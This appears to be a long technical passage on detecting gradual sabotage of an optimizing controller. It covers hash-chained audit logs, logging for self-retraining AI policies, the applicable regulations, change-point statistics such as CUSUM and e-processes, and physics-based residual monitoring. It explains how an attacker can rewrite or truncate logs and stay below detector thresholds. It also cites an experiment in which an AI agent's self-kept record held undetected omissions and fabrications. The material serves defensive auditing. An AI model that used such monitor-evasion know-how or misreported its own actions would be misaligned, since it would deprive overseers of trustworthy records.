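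An *append-only transparency log* publishes such roots and adds a second kind of proof, which shows that the newer tree contains all of the older one unchanged. The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, which records the certificates that browsers use to check a website's identity. According to *Right to History*, it now covers billions of certificates. These methods are well tested. *NovaFabric* (2026), a system for recording what AI agents do, traces them through Schneier and Kelsey's logs for untrusted computers to Haber and Stornetta's linked time-stamps. A plain chain is enough for a plant with a few changes a week. A tree is more useful to a supplier that serves hundreds of sites and wants to prove one customer's entries without showing the rest.

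### Who holds the latest hash

The forger in the toy example can also recompute all the hashes. The resulting log, with the hashes 870, 570 and 223, is internally consistent, so only someone who wrote down 853 beforehand can tell that it is false.

*BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for AI agents that design genetic sequences, discusses this weakness in the system's log. One administrator controls both the log and the program that verifies it, and so could rewrite the chain from any point. Removing entries from the end is even simpler, because the first two entries of a valid three-entry chain also form a valid chain. Whoever keeps the latest hash should therefore also keep the number of entries.

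Who should hold the hash depends on who is under suspicion. If the suspect is a single engineer, another department may be independent enough. But if an auditor cannot rule out management, the hash should go to a regulator, an insurer or a public transparency log. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that an append-only log that a company runs for itself still requires everyone else to trust the company. Confidentiality is no obstacle, since the hash does not reveal the settings.

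Entries made since the last deposit can still be rewritten, which is a reason to deposit the hash daily rather than quarterly. A deposited hash also locks in the reasons recorded for each change, so an engineer who comes under suspicion in June cannot go back and give a better explanation for changes made in January.

### Comparing the log with the running controller

Hashes protect existing entries, but they don't help if someone changed a setting and no entry was written. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) explicitly excludes completeness from its design goals. Its design guarantees the integrity of the events it receives, but not that every event reaches it.

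Zhao proves that the log alone cannot close this gap. The proof compares two possible histories of the same month. In the first, an engineer made two approved changes. In the second, there was also a third, unapproved change, which the engineer left out of the log. The log is identical in both, so no method of reading it can distinguish them, however good the log's signatures and hashes are. An auditor needs a record that somebody else writes. The proof assumes that this second writer is accurate and beyond the control of the people under audit.

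Zhao reports an experiment that showed this difference in practice. Dai and colleagues injected 28 omissions and fabrications into the record that the software running an AI agent kept about itself. A hash chain over that record flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28.

The temperature controller itself is the obvious second record. A program reads the controller's full configuration, hashes it and compares the result with the hash in the latest entry. A mismatch means either that someone changed a setting without recording it or that the controller never applied a recorded change. Comparing the settings one by one then shows which happened.

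The readout must be independent of the machine that makes the edits. A compromised engineering workstation could report the approved settings while the controller ran others, just as fast16 could infect the computer used to check its results. Reading the configuration directly from the controller with a separate device removes at least that shared point of failure.

Timing matters less for slow sabotage than for other attacks. A daily comparison would easily catch an unrecorded cut to q that stays in place, but it would probably miss a change as short as Stuxnet's speed commands. To catch brief changes, the operator has to copy the controller's event journal to another system as the controller writes it.

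A single unexplained difference in the comparison refutes the claim that every change went through review, but confirming the claim takes an independent record that covers the entire period and would have shown any exception. If part of that record is missing, Zhao recommends calling the claim undecidable and reporting the missing record as a separate finding, because an auditor might otherwise mistake a storage failure for misconduct.

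### Controllers that keep learning

A policy that retrains while in use needs a different kind of entry, because an approver could not interpret a list of new parameters. Nagaraj (2026) designs a log for such systems in *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI*. Each entry must include a measure of how far behaviour has changed, a hash of the system's state, and the time.

The behavioural measure uses a fixed set of inputs, which the firm and its independent validator choose when they first approve the system. After each update, a program runs these inputs through the old version and the new one and computes the KL divergence between the two sets of outputs:

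change at step t = KL(outputs of version t−1, outputs of version t)

Nagaraj prefers this to measuring how far the parameters moved, because movements of the same size can have very different effects. In a test on a 24-parameter classifier, two changes of equal size were made in different directions, and one altered the classifier's behaviour about 2.3 times as much as the other.

The state hash combines the new parameters, the previous hash and a hash of the latest training data, so it ties each version to its predecessor and its training data. In a ten-step example, Nagaraj slightly altered the parameters recorded at step 3, and all eight hashes from that step onwards changed.

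The program adds up the behavioural changes and writes an entry whenever the total since the last one passes a threshold, because an entry after every update would produce far too many. Over 500 updates, a frozen classifier produced no entries, a slow learner produced 29 and a fast learner produced 128. The validator learns what rate to expect, so an unusually long gap between entries is a warning if the system is supposed to be learning.

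Nagaraj describes the running total as a measure of activity, not of distance from the approved version, which is a serious limitation here. For a controller whose output varies around an average with a standard deviation of 1, the KL divergence between two versions is half the square of the difference between their averages. If a hundred updates each move the average by 0.1 in the same direction, each adds 0.005 to the total, which reaches 0.5. The average has then moved by 10, and the divergence from the approved version is 50. If the updates alternate up and down instead, the total is still 0.5, but the divergence from the approved version is zero.

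An operator worried about slow sabotage should therefore also record in every entry how far the current version diverges from the approved baseline, the same fixed reference used in the entry for q. In the second half of the paper, Nagaraj drops the assumption that the firm reports honestly and makes a comparison of this kind using test inputs that the validator keeps secret. Even then, some changes are too small to detect, a limit discussed in a later section.

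The tests used a tiny model and simulated learning. They confirm that the bookkeeping works as designed, but give little evidence of the resources needed to run it on a large policy that updates a dozen times a day. Since nobody can approve each update to such a policy, people have to approve the reward, the sources of training data and how far the policy may move before it needs a new review.

### What the rules require

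In the United States, plants that handle large quantities of dangerous chemicals must follow *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, a standard from OSHA, the federal workplace safety regulator. Before changing a process's chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures, the employer must consider the technical basis for the change, its effect on safety and health, how long it will last and who has to authorise it. These match the reason, predicted effect, expiry date and approver in the entry above. The standard has no counterpart to the entry's change from baseline.

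It also exempts any "replacement in kind", which it defines as a replacement that satisfies the design specification. Swapping a worn valve for one of the same type clearly qualifies, but settings are harder to classify. If the specification allowed q to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5, an employer could argue that all thirty-four cuts were replacements in kind, because q never fell below 0.503. Primatech, a process safety consultancy, observes that creeping changes often bypass management of change because people consider them minor.

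OSHA does require one review of the whole process, in which a team updates the plant's hazard analysis at least every five years to make it consistent with the current process. This could reveal cumulative change, but the team can also meet the requirement by rewriting the analysis to fit a process that has drifted. Thirty-four weekly cuts would take about eight months, so they could begin and end between two reviews. Employers must also keep every version of the analysis for the life of the process, which is more useful to an auditor because the oldest version can serve as a fixed reference. Compliance audits, due every three years, check whether the plant has adequate procedures and follows them, but a patient saboteur may well have followed those procedures.

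Security guidance for industrial systems is closer to the five steps. In the 2023 revision of its guide to operational technology security, the US standards institute NIST applies its general catalogue of security controls to industrial equipment. The controls include keeping a documented baseline configuration, reviewing changes before they take effect and protecting audit records. The international IEC 62443 standards also include configuration changes among the events that a control system should log. Both are good at exposing an edit that bypassed review, but they don't reliably expose the combined effect of approved edits, because NIST's baseline is the current approved configuration and changes with each approval. An operator who keeps the old baselines can still compare them with the current configuration to see that combined effect.

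The European Union's AI Act sets a logging duty and a rule on change for systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires these systems to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime, including events that help to identify a risk or a "substantial modification". Neither applies yet. According to the law firm Cooley, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses, such as recruitment and critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

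Many optimizers will fall outside these rules. Under the amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), AI used only for purposes such as performance optimisation or convenience, with no safety aspect, is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A controller that keeps an office comfortable would probably qualify for this exemption, but one that keeps a reactor from overheating would not. AI in machinery now comes mainly under separate machinery rules, which the European Commission still has to extend.

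A *substantial modification* requires a new conformity assessment. It is a change that the initial assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Because the initial assessment remains the baseline, the rule could in principle catch cumulative change, much as the FDA's guidance on medical software does. But the definition is worded for "a change" and includes no method for adding up many. CERRE leaves open a case very close to slow sabotage, in which a personnel department uses the supplier's settings page to adjust the weights that rank job applicants. This may change the risks without changing any code or training data. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines.

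Systems that continue to learn have more leeway, because changes that the provider planned and documented in the initial assessment do not count as substantial modifications if they stay within the limits set there. CERRE notes that providers can choose how broadly to define that assessment. A broader definition allows the objective to change more without a new assessment.

Zhao observes that Article 12 requires records but does not specify which ones would settle a particular claim or who should write them, and the technical standards on logging were still drafts in September 2026. Providers must keep the logs they control for an appropriate period of at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. A provider that kept logs for only six months would have lost the records of about the first seven of thirty-four weekly cuts by the time of the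 last. Records of changes to the objective should be kept at least as long as the approved baseline they refer to. Privacy law need not prevent this, because the design in *aiAuthZ* can erase the sensitive contents of old entries while leaving the chain of hashes intact.

### What a complete log leaves out

Even a complete, unaltered log proves only that certain people approved certain changes, not that the changes were wise or that the approvers understood them. A perfect record of the changes that made GPT-4o flatter its users would have contained only honest approvals. All thirty-four cuts to q could likewise appear in the log, each with a plausible reason and a genuine signature. The log does make it possible to test statistically whether the edits lean in one direction, but someone still has to interpret the result.

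A log of settings also misses tampering with what the controller measures. If someone keeps a warm object near the thermometer, the room will be too cold even though every setting matches its log entry and every hash is correct. An operator can find this only by examining the readings or checking them against a second thermometer. Recalibrating the thermometer in software should leave an entry, as long as the inventory includes the calibration.

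## Detecting a gradual change in a stream of data

When an objective shifts in a way that the log doesn't record, the operator has to look for the effects. The room's temperature, the heater's power use and the edits in the log are all streams of numbers that vary for ordinary reasons. Change-point detection helps an operator decide whether the variation has become too one-sided to attribute to chance, and roughly when that began. It doesn't identify the cause, so an alarm is only a reason to investigate.

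### Four choices

Anyone setting up a detector has to choose what to measure, what to compare it with, how much change to tolerate and how many false alarms to accept.

The best measurement to monitor is the one sabotage would change most relative to its normal variation. The weight q has no normal variation, so an operator who can read it from the controller only needs to subtract it from the approved baseline. Statistics are useful when nobody can read the change directly, such as when someone puts a warm object near the thermometer or trains a policy on the wrong reward. For the temperature controller, an operator can use the room's daily average temperature from a second, independent thermometer, recorded as degrees below target so that sabotage raises the number. We will assume its normal day-to-day standard deviation is 0.15 degrees.

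The detector should compare new data with a fixed reference, in this case the average and standard deviation from the weeks after the baseline was approved.

An operator who investigates every change will waste a lot of time on harmless ones. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) therefore monitors a model's average loss and looks for a rise well above its normal level, rather than for any change in the data. The operator of the room might decide that a change of half a standard deviation, or 0.075 degrees, is not worth a visit.

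The last choice is the false-alarm interval, and a conventional threshold can be a poor guide to it. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, ran several common detectors once a day for 30 days on data that had not changed. One of them, the population stability index, compares histograms and usually raises an alarm above 0.2. It raised an alarm on all 30 days when there were 50 records a day, but on fewer than two days when there were 200. An operator can run the same check on known good data before relying on any detector.

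### Shewhart charts and weighted averages

The oldest method is the Shewhart chart, which raises an alarm when a single reading lies more than three standard deviations from the mean (the "three-sigma limits"). If readings are independent and follow a normal distribution, false alarms occur about once in 370 readings.

A Shewhart chart works well for large, sudden changes, but it tests each reading separately, so it doesn't combine the evidence from ten slightly cold days in a row.

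An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) keeps some memory of earlier readings:

z_t = λ × x_t + (1 − λ) × z_(t−1)

Here x_t is today's reading and z_t is the running average. With λ = 0.2, today's reading gets a weight of 20%, yesterday's 16%, and the one before 12.8%. Averaging cancels much of the noise, so the alarm limits can be tighter. In the version in *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, the limits settle at about one standard deviation from the mean instead of three.

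### CUSUM

CUSUM adds up the deviations instead of averaging them:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − mean − k)

The alarm sounds when S_t exceeds a threshold h. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains the formula as two changes to a plain running total, which would drift further and further from zero even if nothing had changed. The first subtracts the tolerance k from every reading, so the total tends to fall unless there is a shift larger than k. The second resets the total to zero whenever it would go negative, so a long quiet period doesn't offset a later change.

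In an example from the textbook chapter, with k = 0.5 and h = 5 standard deviations, the mean rises by about 1.3 standard deviations at the eighth reading. The next five readings are 1.95, 1.89, 1.86, 1.14 and 1.43 standard deviations above the old mean, all well below the three-sigma limit. The sum rises from 0.14 before the change to 1.59, 2.99, 4.35, 4.98 and 5.91, passing h and triggering the alarm on the fifth of these readings.

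A single sum of this kind detects only increases. A *two-sided* chart runs a second, mirror-image sum for decreases, and alarms when either passes h. The textbook chapter gives these averages for two-sided charts:

| Sudden shift, in standard deviations | Shewhart, three-sigma limits | EWMA, λ = 0.2 | CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false-alarm interval) | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 40.4 | 38.0 |
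| 1 | 43.9 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.6 |

For daily readings, the two-sided CUSUM takes 38 days on average to detect a shift of half a standard deviation, compared with 155 days for the Shewhart chart, and it gives fewer false alarms. The Shewhart chart is faster only for shifts of about three standard deviations or more, so many operators run both. An operator who only needs to detect a colder room can drop one of the two sums. The average time between false alarms then roughly doubles, to about 930 days, because each sum causes half of the false alarms.

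Raising h reduces false alarms and delays detection only slightly. According to an approximation that Bourazas gives, raising h from 5 to 6 lengthens the two-sided interval between false alarms from 465 days to nearly 1,300, while detecting a shift of one standard deviation takes only two days longer.

The best k is half the shift that the operator most wants to catch. Bourazas cites a proof by Moustakides that no chart with the same false-alarm interval detects a sudden shift of that size faster than a chart with this k. The proof does not cover a shift that grows slowly.

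### A slow ramp

If a saboteur makes one of the thirty-four cuts to q each week, the room gets colder by about 0.01 standard deviations a day. This example ignores noise and treats the cooling as linear. After 50 days the shift is 0.5, equal to k, and S is still zero. S then grows by 0.01 on day 51, 0.02 on day 52, and so on, reaching 4.96 on day 81 and 5.28 on day 82, when the alarm sounds. By then the shift is about 0.8 standard deviations, and the saboteur has made twelve of the thirty-four cuts.

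On the same ramp, the EWMA would alarm on day 102. The Shewhart chart would alarm only after day 300, when the shift itself reaches three standard deviations. All thirty-four cuts together move the room by less than three standard deviations.

Real readings are noisy, and noise usually makes the alarm come earlier. It can raise the CUSUM sum before day 50, and on a Shewhart chart one unusually cold day can cross a limit that the average is still far from. By a rough calculation, a CUSUM chart has an even chance of alarming by about day 60 and a Shewhart chart by about day 93. CUSUM is still clearly better, but its lead is about a month, or five cuts, compared with seven months in the noise-free calculation.

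A smaller tolerance helps up to a point. Bourazas lists the h that gives a one-sided chart a false-alarm interval of 1,000 days for several values of k. Applied to the noise-free ramp, they give:

| k | h | Day of alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5.071 | 82 |
| 0.25 | 8.585 | 66 |
| 0.10 | 14.764 | 64 |

Halving k saves sixteen days, but reducing it further saves only two more. A small k also makes the chart alarm on small, lasting changes that nobody minds, such as a draughty new door.

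CUSUM also estimates when the change began, taking the first reading after the sum was last zero. For a gradual change this estimate is late. On the noise-free ramp it is day 51, when eight of the cuts are already in the log. An auditor should therefore start searching the log well before the estimated date, preferably at the approved baseline.

### When nobody knows the size of the shift

CUSUM is a special case of a *likelihood ratio* test, which compares how probable the data would be with and without a particular change. Setting k fixes the size of that change in advance. The *generalised likelihood ratio* test instead finds, for every possible starting day, the size of shift that best fits the readings since then. It raises an alarm if the best combination of day and size fits much better than no change.

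With normal readings measured in standard deviations from the baseline mean, the score for a change that began n readings ago is:

(sum of the last n readings)² / 2n

The test takes the largest score over all n. On the noise-free ramp at day 82, the best fit is a sudden shift on day 28. This is still later than the ramp's true start, but 23 days closer to it than CUSUM's estimate.

The drawback is that every new reading adds another possible starting day to check. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, note that memory and computing time grow at least in proportion to the length of the stream. One reading a day for ten years gives only about 3,650 starting days, which a computer can handle easily, but a plant with thousands of sensors that report every second would need a shortcut. The usual shortcut is to consider only starting days within a recent window. The best window length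 depends on the size of the change, which nobody knows beforehand, and a window of a few weeks would suit a sudden fault much better than a ramp lasting months.

### The shortest possible detection time

There is a limit to how fast any method can be. Suppose a test may have at most a probability α of ever raising a false alarm, however long it runs. A classical result, which Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2025), in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests*, prove in a very general form, gives a lower bound on the average number of readings it needs after a change:

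average detection time ≥ log(1/α) / KL divergence

The logarithm is natural. The numerator is the amount of evidence the test has to collect, and the KL divergence between the data after the change and the data before it is the average amount of evidence in each new reading. For a shift of δ standard deviations, the divergence is δ²/2. With α = 1%, the bound is about 9 days for a shift of one standard deviation, 37 days for half a standard deviation and 921 days for a tenth.

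Halving the shift therefore quadruples the time needed to detect it. The first cut to q cools the room by 0.010 degrees, or 0.07 standard deviations. Any test of the daily temperature would take at least about five and a half years on average to detect that cut alone, but the cut appears in the log immediately.

By this formula, an operator can lower the bound more by using a better instrument than by accepting more false alarms. Halving the noise cuts the bound to a quarter, while raising α from 1% to 10% only halves it.

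The bound assumes independent readings and a constant shift, so it is only a guide for a ramp. On a ramp, the evidence per day grows with the square of the shift, and the total reaches log(100) around day 65, even for a test designed for exactly that slope. This suggests that a better test of the same readings could not improve much on CUSUM, although the two tests are not strictly comparable, because a CUSUM chart that runs forever is certain to raise a false alarm eventually.

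### Tests that allow continual checking

Most textbook tests assume that somebody collects a fixed amount of data and tests it once. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) points out that someone who runs a test with a 5% false-alarm rate every day for a year will almost certainly get false alarms, even from a stable model.

One solution is an *e-process*, which works like a gambler's bankroll. Suppose honest engineers raise q as often as they lower it. A gambler starts with one dollar and, before each edit, bets half the money at even odds that q will go down. A cut multiplies the money by 1.5, and an increase multiplies it by 0.5. If the edits are balanced, the gambler cannot expect to gain. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the balance ever reaches $100 is then at most 1%, however often anyone checks it. If every edit is a cut, the gambler has $86 after eleven edits and $130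 after twelve.

An operator who sets the alarm at $100 would therefore stop the series at the twelfth cut, with at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm. The alarm would show only that the edits lean one way, and a long rise in heating prices could also cause that.

An e-process is slow to detect sabotage that begins after a long quiet period. If twenty balanced edits came before the sabotage, the gambler would have six cents left when it began and would need nineteen cuts to reach $100. Shin and colleagues solve this with an *e-detector*. One version opens a new one-dollar account before every edit and adds up the balances. In the same example, the total passes $100 by the ninth cut, whatever happened before the sabotage.

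In exchange, the guarantee is weaker. If nothing has changed, the expected total is at most one dollar per edit so far. An alarm requires a total of $100, so false alarms still occur, but at least 100 edits apart on average. Shin and colleagues show that this holds even when the readings depend on each other and their distribution is unknown, provided that each bet is fair while nothing has changed. Their example is a basketball team's winning margins, for which they assume little more than that no margin exceeds 80 points. When set to keep false alarms at least 1,000 games apart on average, the method detected the Cleveland Cavaliers' improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned.

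Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, measured how much this matters when trying to detect that a language model that grades other models' answers has changed its standards. Li had the current grader repeatedly re-score a fixed reference set of 200 answers that people had already graded, then ran three tests on the resulting scores from two datasets.

| Test | False alarms when nothing changed | Detection of a subtle real change |
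|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test, repeated at every new score | 75% and 67% of streams | Not meaningful with so many false alarms |
| Page–Hinkley, a relative of CUSUM | 8% and 3% | 8% and 40% |
| E-process | 3% and 3% | 97% and 83% |

The change was a switch to a newer version of the grading model, which moved average scores by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The result is strong evidence against repeating an ordinary test. It is weaker evidence about CUSUM in general, because a CUSUM works best on the shift it is tuned for and Li tested only one configuration. The switch was also sudden, so the experiment does not show how an e-process would handle a gradual change.

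### Gradual drift in a simulated lander

In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) tested a gradual change in a simulated lunar lander flown by a trained policy. They fitted eight detectors to 30 normal flights. They then flew 20 flights with each of nine faults, introducing the fault at step 166 of each flight, which lasted up to 500 steps. For the gradual fault, they exaggerated the lander's movement in each step by a factor that grew for 200 steps and then stayed constant.

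The main score, AUROC, is the probability that a detector rates a moment in a faulty flight as more suspicious than the same moment in a normal one. Guessing would score 0.5. The best detector scored 0.869 on the gradual fault. It used a group of neural networks to predict the lander's next state and measured how wrong they were. But its first alarm came an average of 326 steps after the fault began, with flights that had no alarm counted as the maximum of 334. The researchers had set the alarm threshold at the largest error seen in normal flights reserved for setting it, and the error during gradual drift rarely exceeded that. Lowering the threshold enough to flag 95% of the drifting steps would also have flagged 49% of the normal ones.

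A detector based on simple statistics over a moving window had a lower AUROC, 0.799, but raised an alarm after 81 steps. An operator who chose by AUROC alone would have picked the detector that hardly ever raised an alarm in time.

CUSUM averaged 0.495 across all nine faults, no better than guessing. Mittag and colleagues had expected it to suit gradual drift, but it was not the best method for that either. It probably did badly because a landing has no stable average for it to start from. Its scores tended to rise late in the flight even when nothing was wrong. CUSUM is better suited to a room held near one temperature, though the room's daily readings also need correcting for the weather.

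The benchmark used one simulator and one policy, and the fault altered the lander's physics, not its objective. The drift took 200 steps, not months. The benchmark is therefore better evidence on how to choose and set up a detector than on how likely a detector is to catch slow sabotage.

### Correlated readings

All the false-alarm intervals in the table assume that daily readings are independent. But temperatures are correlated from one day to the next, because a cold spell can last a week. Bourazas gives the example of a one-sided CUSUM designed for 200 readings between false alarms. If each deviation carries over half of the previous one, the interval falls to 38 readings.

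The standard remedy is to predict each reading from the previous ones and chart the residuals, which are roughly independent. This restores the false-alarm interval, but it makes real changes harder to see. When half of each deviation carries over to the next day, a lasting shift of one standard deviation in the temperature appears as only 0.58 standard deviations in the residuals. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, the average delay is then about 28 days. The 10-day delay in the table was never achievable for such a room, because correlated daily readings contain less evidence than the same number of independent ones.

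### Many charts at once

A plant may have a hundred charts, one for each sensor or setting. If each gives a false alarm every 465 days, the plant gets one roughly every five days, and the staff will soon stop investigating them.

The operator can restore the original interval between false alarms for the whole plant by raising h on every chart from 5 to about 9.6. Detecting a shift of one standard deviation then takes about 20 days instead of about 10, and the noise-free ramp triggers an alarm on day 94 instead of day 82. The added delay is modest for a hundredfold reduction in false alarms. Singh also reports that correcting for the number of variables reduced false alarms but made detection less sensitive. However, the published counts on unchanged data are identical with and without the correction, so the experiment is weak evidence about the size of the effect.

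A single average over the whole stream can hide a change that affects only one part of it. Li simulated a mild drop in quality confined to one topic, and a monitor that pooled all topics never detected it at any of three sampling rates. Separate monitors for each topic did detect it, even with thresholds raised to account for the number of monitors.

### Baselines that already contain sabotage

Every method described so far requires a baseline for normal behavior, which operators usually estimate from past data. If the sabotage had already started when that data was recorded, the detector will treat some of the sabotage as normal.

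Suppose the operator calibrates the room's chart on 100 days during which the temperature shift grew from zero to one standard deviation and then stopped growing. The calculated mean will be about half a standard deviation too high, so the shift will look half its true size. CUSUM will take about 40 days to detect it on average, instead of about 10. Detection will take even longer if the operator also raises h until the chart gives no alarms on the old data, which assumes that every past alarm was false.

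Methods that need no baseline have the same problem. Farran's monitor works from the first observation, but it tests only for later changes, so it treats the system's state at the start of monitoring as normal. Its signal also fades after a change, because the altered readings enter the sample it compares new readings with.

The safest calibration data come from the period just after someone reviewed and approved the baseline, or from a supervised test run with the baseline settings restored. The operator should store the data with the baseline and include their hash in the log. The mean, k and h belong in the inventory, like any other safety threshold.

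## Monitoring the physical process in an industrial plant

Physical laws relate a plant's measurements to its commands. When a pump fills a tank, for example, the level must rise by an amount that can be calculated from the flow and the size of the tank. Operators can use these relations to find changes that never appear in a configuration log, such as a false sensor reading or a valve that no longer responds to commands.

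### Checking measurements against a model

An engineer builds a model that predicts the process's next measurement from the current one and the commands. A program then subtracts each prediction from the actual measurement to get the residual, and tests whether the residuals are persistently biased in one direction.

For a tank, the model is a mass balance:

next level = current level + (inflow − outflow) / base area

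Suppose the tank's base covers 1 square metre, the outlet is shut and a pump adds 2 litres a second. The level should rise by 2 millimetres a second. If the gauge reports a rise of 1.5 millimetres a second, the residual is −0.5 millimetres, which noise could easily hide in a single reading. A CUSUM test that allows 0.2 millimetres of error per reading adds the remaining 0.3 to a running total every second. With a threshold of 15 millimetres, it raises an alarm after 51 seconds, when the real level is about 26 millimetres above the reported one.

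Few processes are as simple as a tank, so engineers often fit the model to recorded data instead. They should fit it only once, to data from just after the baseline was approved, so that it too is a fixed reference.

Chamanbaz, Dabbene and Bouffanais (2019), in *A Physics-Based Attack Detection Technique in Cyber-Physical Systems*, used a predictive controller's own predictions to detect attacks. They required each new plan to stay close to the controller's earlier plans. The residual was the gap between the measured tank level and the level planned several steps before, and they used a CUSUM test to detect persistent gaps. Requiring plans to stay closer together improves security but makes the control more cautious. In their simulation of two connected tanks, falsifying one level reading was enough to make both overflow. The method is designed to detect false measurements and commands. It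 would miss a changed weight in the controller's objective, because the controller would plan with the new weight and then carry out that plan.

### Rating a detector by the damage it allows

In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (2016), Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues first tested attack detection on a room-sized water treatment plant, where one stage adds acid to keep the water near pH 7. When they falsified the pH reading, a test of single residuals and a CUSUM test both raised an alarm. When they kept the acid pump running while reporting that it was off, only the CUSUM test raised an alarm.

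Urbina and colleagues argued that such successes prove little, because a capable attacker may know the model, the test and the threshold, and stay below the alarm. No detector catches that attacker, so the usual scores can't be used to rank detectors. They instead measured how far the attacker could push the process per unit of time, and plotted this against the time between false alarms. The better detector allows less deviation for the same number of false alarms.

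The evaluation used three settings because none could reliably measure both false alarms and the damage an attack causes. Data from a working plant give realistic false alarms, but nobody can attack the plant to measure the damage. A testbed allows attacks within safety limits. A simulation allows any attack, but its false alarms are the least realistic.

In the testbed's water tank, the high-level alarm was 0.3 metres below the rim. The researchers ran twenty undetected attacks, averaging 40 minutes each. A CUSUM test, which accumulates deviations over time, kept the tank from overflowing while averaging one false alarm every 170 minutes. A test without memory of earlier readings could do this only with a threshold so low that it raised many false alarms. The 170-minute figure is a rough estimate because it comes from eight hours of normal operation, or about three false alarms.

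CUSUM accumulates deviations across readings, so an attacker can use up its threshold only once and after that can add only the small tolerance at each reading. Raising the threshold to reduce false alarms therefore helps the attacker little, whereas under a test that checks each reading separately, the attacker can add the whole increase at every reading.

The same ranking held for network traffic from a large US water utility with more than a hundred controllers, and for a simulated power grid. Modelling two closely related signals together reduced the possible deviation further, as long as the attacker controlled only one of them. On the utility's network, 91.5% of the signals were constant, so an operator needs only an alert for changes in their values and doesn't have to model them.

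A more detailed model of the process also slowed the attacker. In the acid stage, an undetected attacker needed less than three minutes to bring the water below pH 5, where it damages the equipment, when the detector used either of two simpler models, and more than five minutes when it used the most detailed one. No model prevented the damage indefinitely, and the comparison covered only detectors that raised a false alarm about every two minutes or more often, which no control room would accept.

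The choice of controller also mattered. In the grid simulation, a controller with an integral term, which adds up past errors and keeps correcting until the error is gone, returned the frequency to 60 hertz despite a corrupted actuator. It gave no lasting protection against a corrupted sensor because it based its corrections on the false reading. All these attacks lasted minutes, so the results don't put an upper limit on the damage that months of sabotage could do.

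### Monitoring how well the controller performs

A residual from a model of the plant can stay near zero after someone changes the objective, because the plant responds to a wrong command just as the model predicts. The operator therefore has to monitor the controller as well. Plants already do this for ordinary maintenance and call it *control-performance monitoring*. Engineers compare the performance of each control loop (one controller with its sensor and valve) with a benchmark, and retune the loop if performance has dropped. According to *The Value and Use of Data in Chemical Engineering Practice* (2022), one engineer in a refinery or chemical plant may be responsible for 400 to 500 loops, so software has to do most of the checking.

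The usual benchmark is the *Harris index*. Every loop has a delay between a command and its effect, and no controller can correct a disturbance before that delay has passed. Some variation is therefore unavoidable, and engineers can estimate how much from routine data if they know the delay. The index divides it by the variation that actually occurs:

Harris index = lowest possible variance / actual variance

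A value of 1 means no controller could hold the process steadier. Suppose the room's controller removes half of each deviation before the next reading, and a new random disturbance arrives each time. The index is then 1 − (1 − 0.5)², or 0.75. After the thirty-four cuts to q, the controller reacts 71% as strongly and removes about 35% of each deviation, so the index falls to 0.58.

A real control loop's performance index can vary a lot from day to day. Horch and Heiber, in *On Evaluating Control Performance on Large Data Sets*, examined 20 loops in a pulp mill, using 424 daily recordings of about 20 minutes each. One loop's index covered the complete range over the period, and another loop that generally behaved well had a very low index on some days. They concluded that single values can mislead and that engineers should follow the trend. Another loop oscillated about once an hour, and the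 20-minute recordings were too short for an algorithm to detect the cycle.

The index also does not detect a shifted target, because it measures variation around the target. If someone lowers the target by a degree and the room temperature follows, the index does not change.

Measuring how much a process varies is of little use for monitoring an optimizing controller. Desborough and Miller, in *Increasing Customer Value of Industrial Control Performance Monitoring*, observed around 2000 that companies install predictive controllers mostly to push a process towards its most profitable limits, not to hold it steady. The performance of these controllers depended more on the limits that operators entered than on how much the process varied. As many as 30% were out of use, and operators had restricted a similar number so tightly that they had almost no effect. Narrowed limits may therefore not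 indicate sabotage, since operators often narrow them simply to make a plant easier to run.

Poor control is common in simpler loops too. Desborough and Miller report a survey of 26,000 loops that use the standard PID method, which reacts to the current error, its running total and its rate of change. The survey rated 32% excellent or acceptable, 22% fair and 10% poor. The remaining 36% were under manual control or stuck at a limit for much of the time, which was normal for some of them. The figures are about 25 years old, but they show why poor performance alone is weak evidence of sabotage.

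### Telling wear from a changed objective

After the thirty-four cuts, the temperature-controlled room settles 1.41 degrees below target instead of 1 degree. A worn heater that delivers only 71% of the commanded heat would have the same effect, as would a thermometer that reads 0.41 degrees too high.

The heater command distinguishes a worn heater from the cut weight. With a worn heater, the controller measures a larger deviation and commands 41% more heat than before. With the cut weight, it commands the same amount as before, although the room is colder. With the false thermometer, neither the command nor the reported temperature changes, and only a second thermometer reveals the problem.

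An operator can check this routinely by running a copy of the approved controller on the same readings and comparing its commands with the real ones. This gives a second residual, for the controller instead of the plant. The first cut to q lowers every command by 1%. Software calculations have no measurement noise, so the difference is visible at once, whereas the chart of daily temperatures would have needed years to detect it. The copy must have the same internal state as the running controller, such as the accumulated error in an integral term. Because both receive the same readings, the comparison cannot expose a corrupted sensor.

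| Cause | What the readings show | Does the plant respond as modelled? | Do commands match the approved controller? | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor tuning from the start | Slow recovery or steady oscillation | Yes | Yes | A small test change of the target |
| Sticking valve | The command keeps moving while the flow stands still, then the flow jumps | No, in a repeating pattern | Yes | Measuring the valve's position |
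| Fouling | More and more effort for the same result, over weeks or months | No, and the gap grows | Yes | Whether cleaning restores the response |
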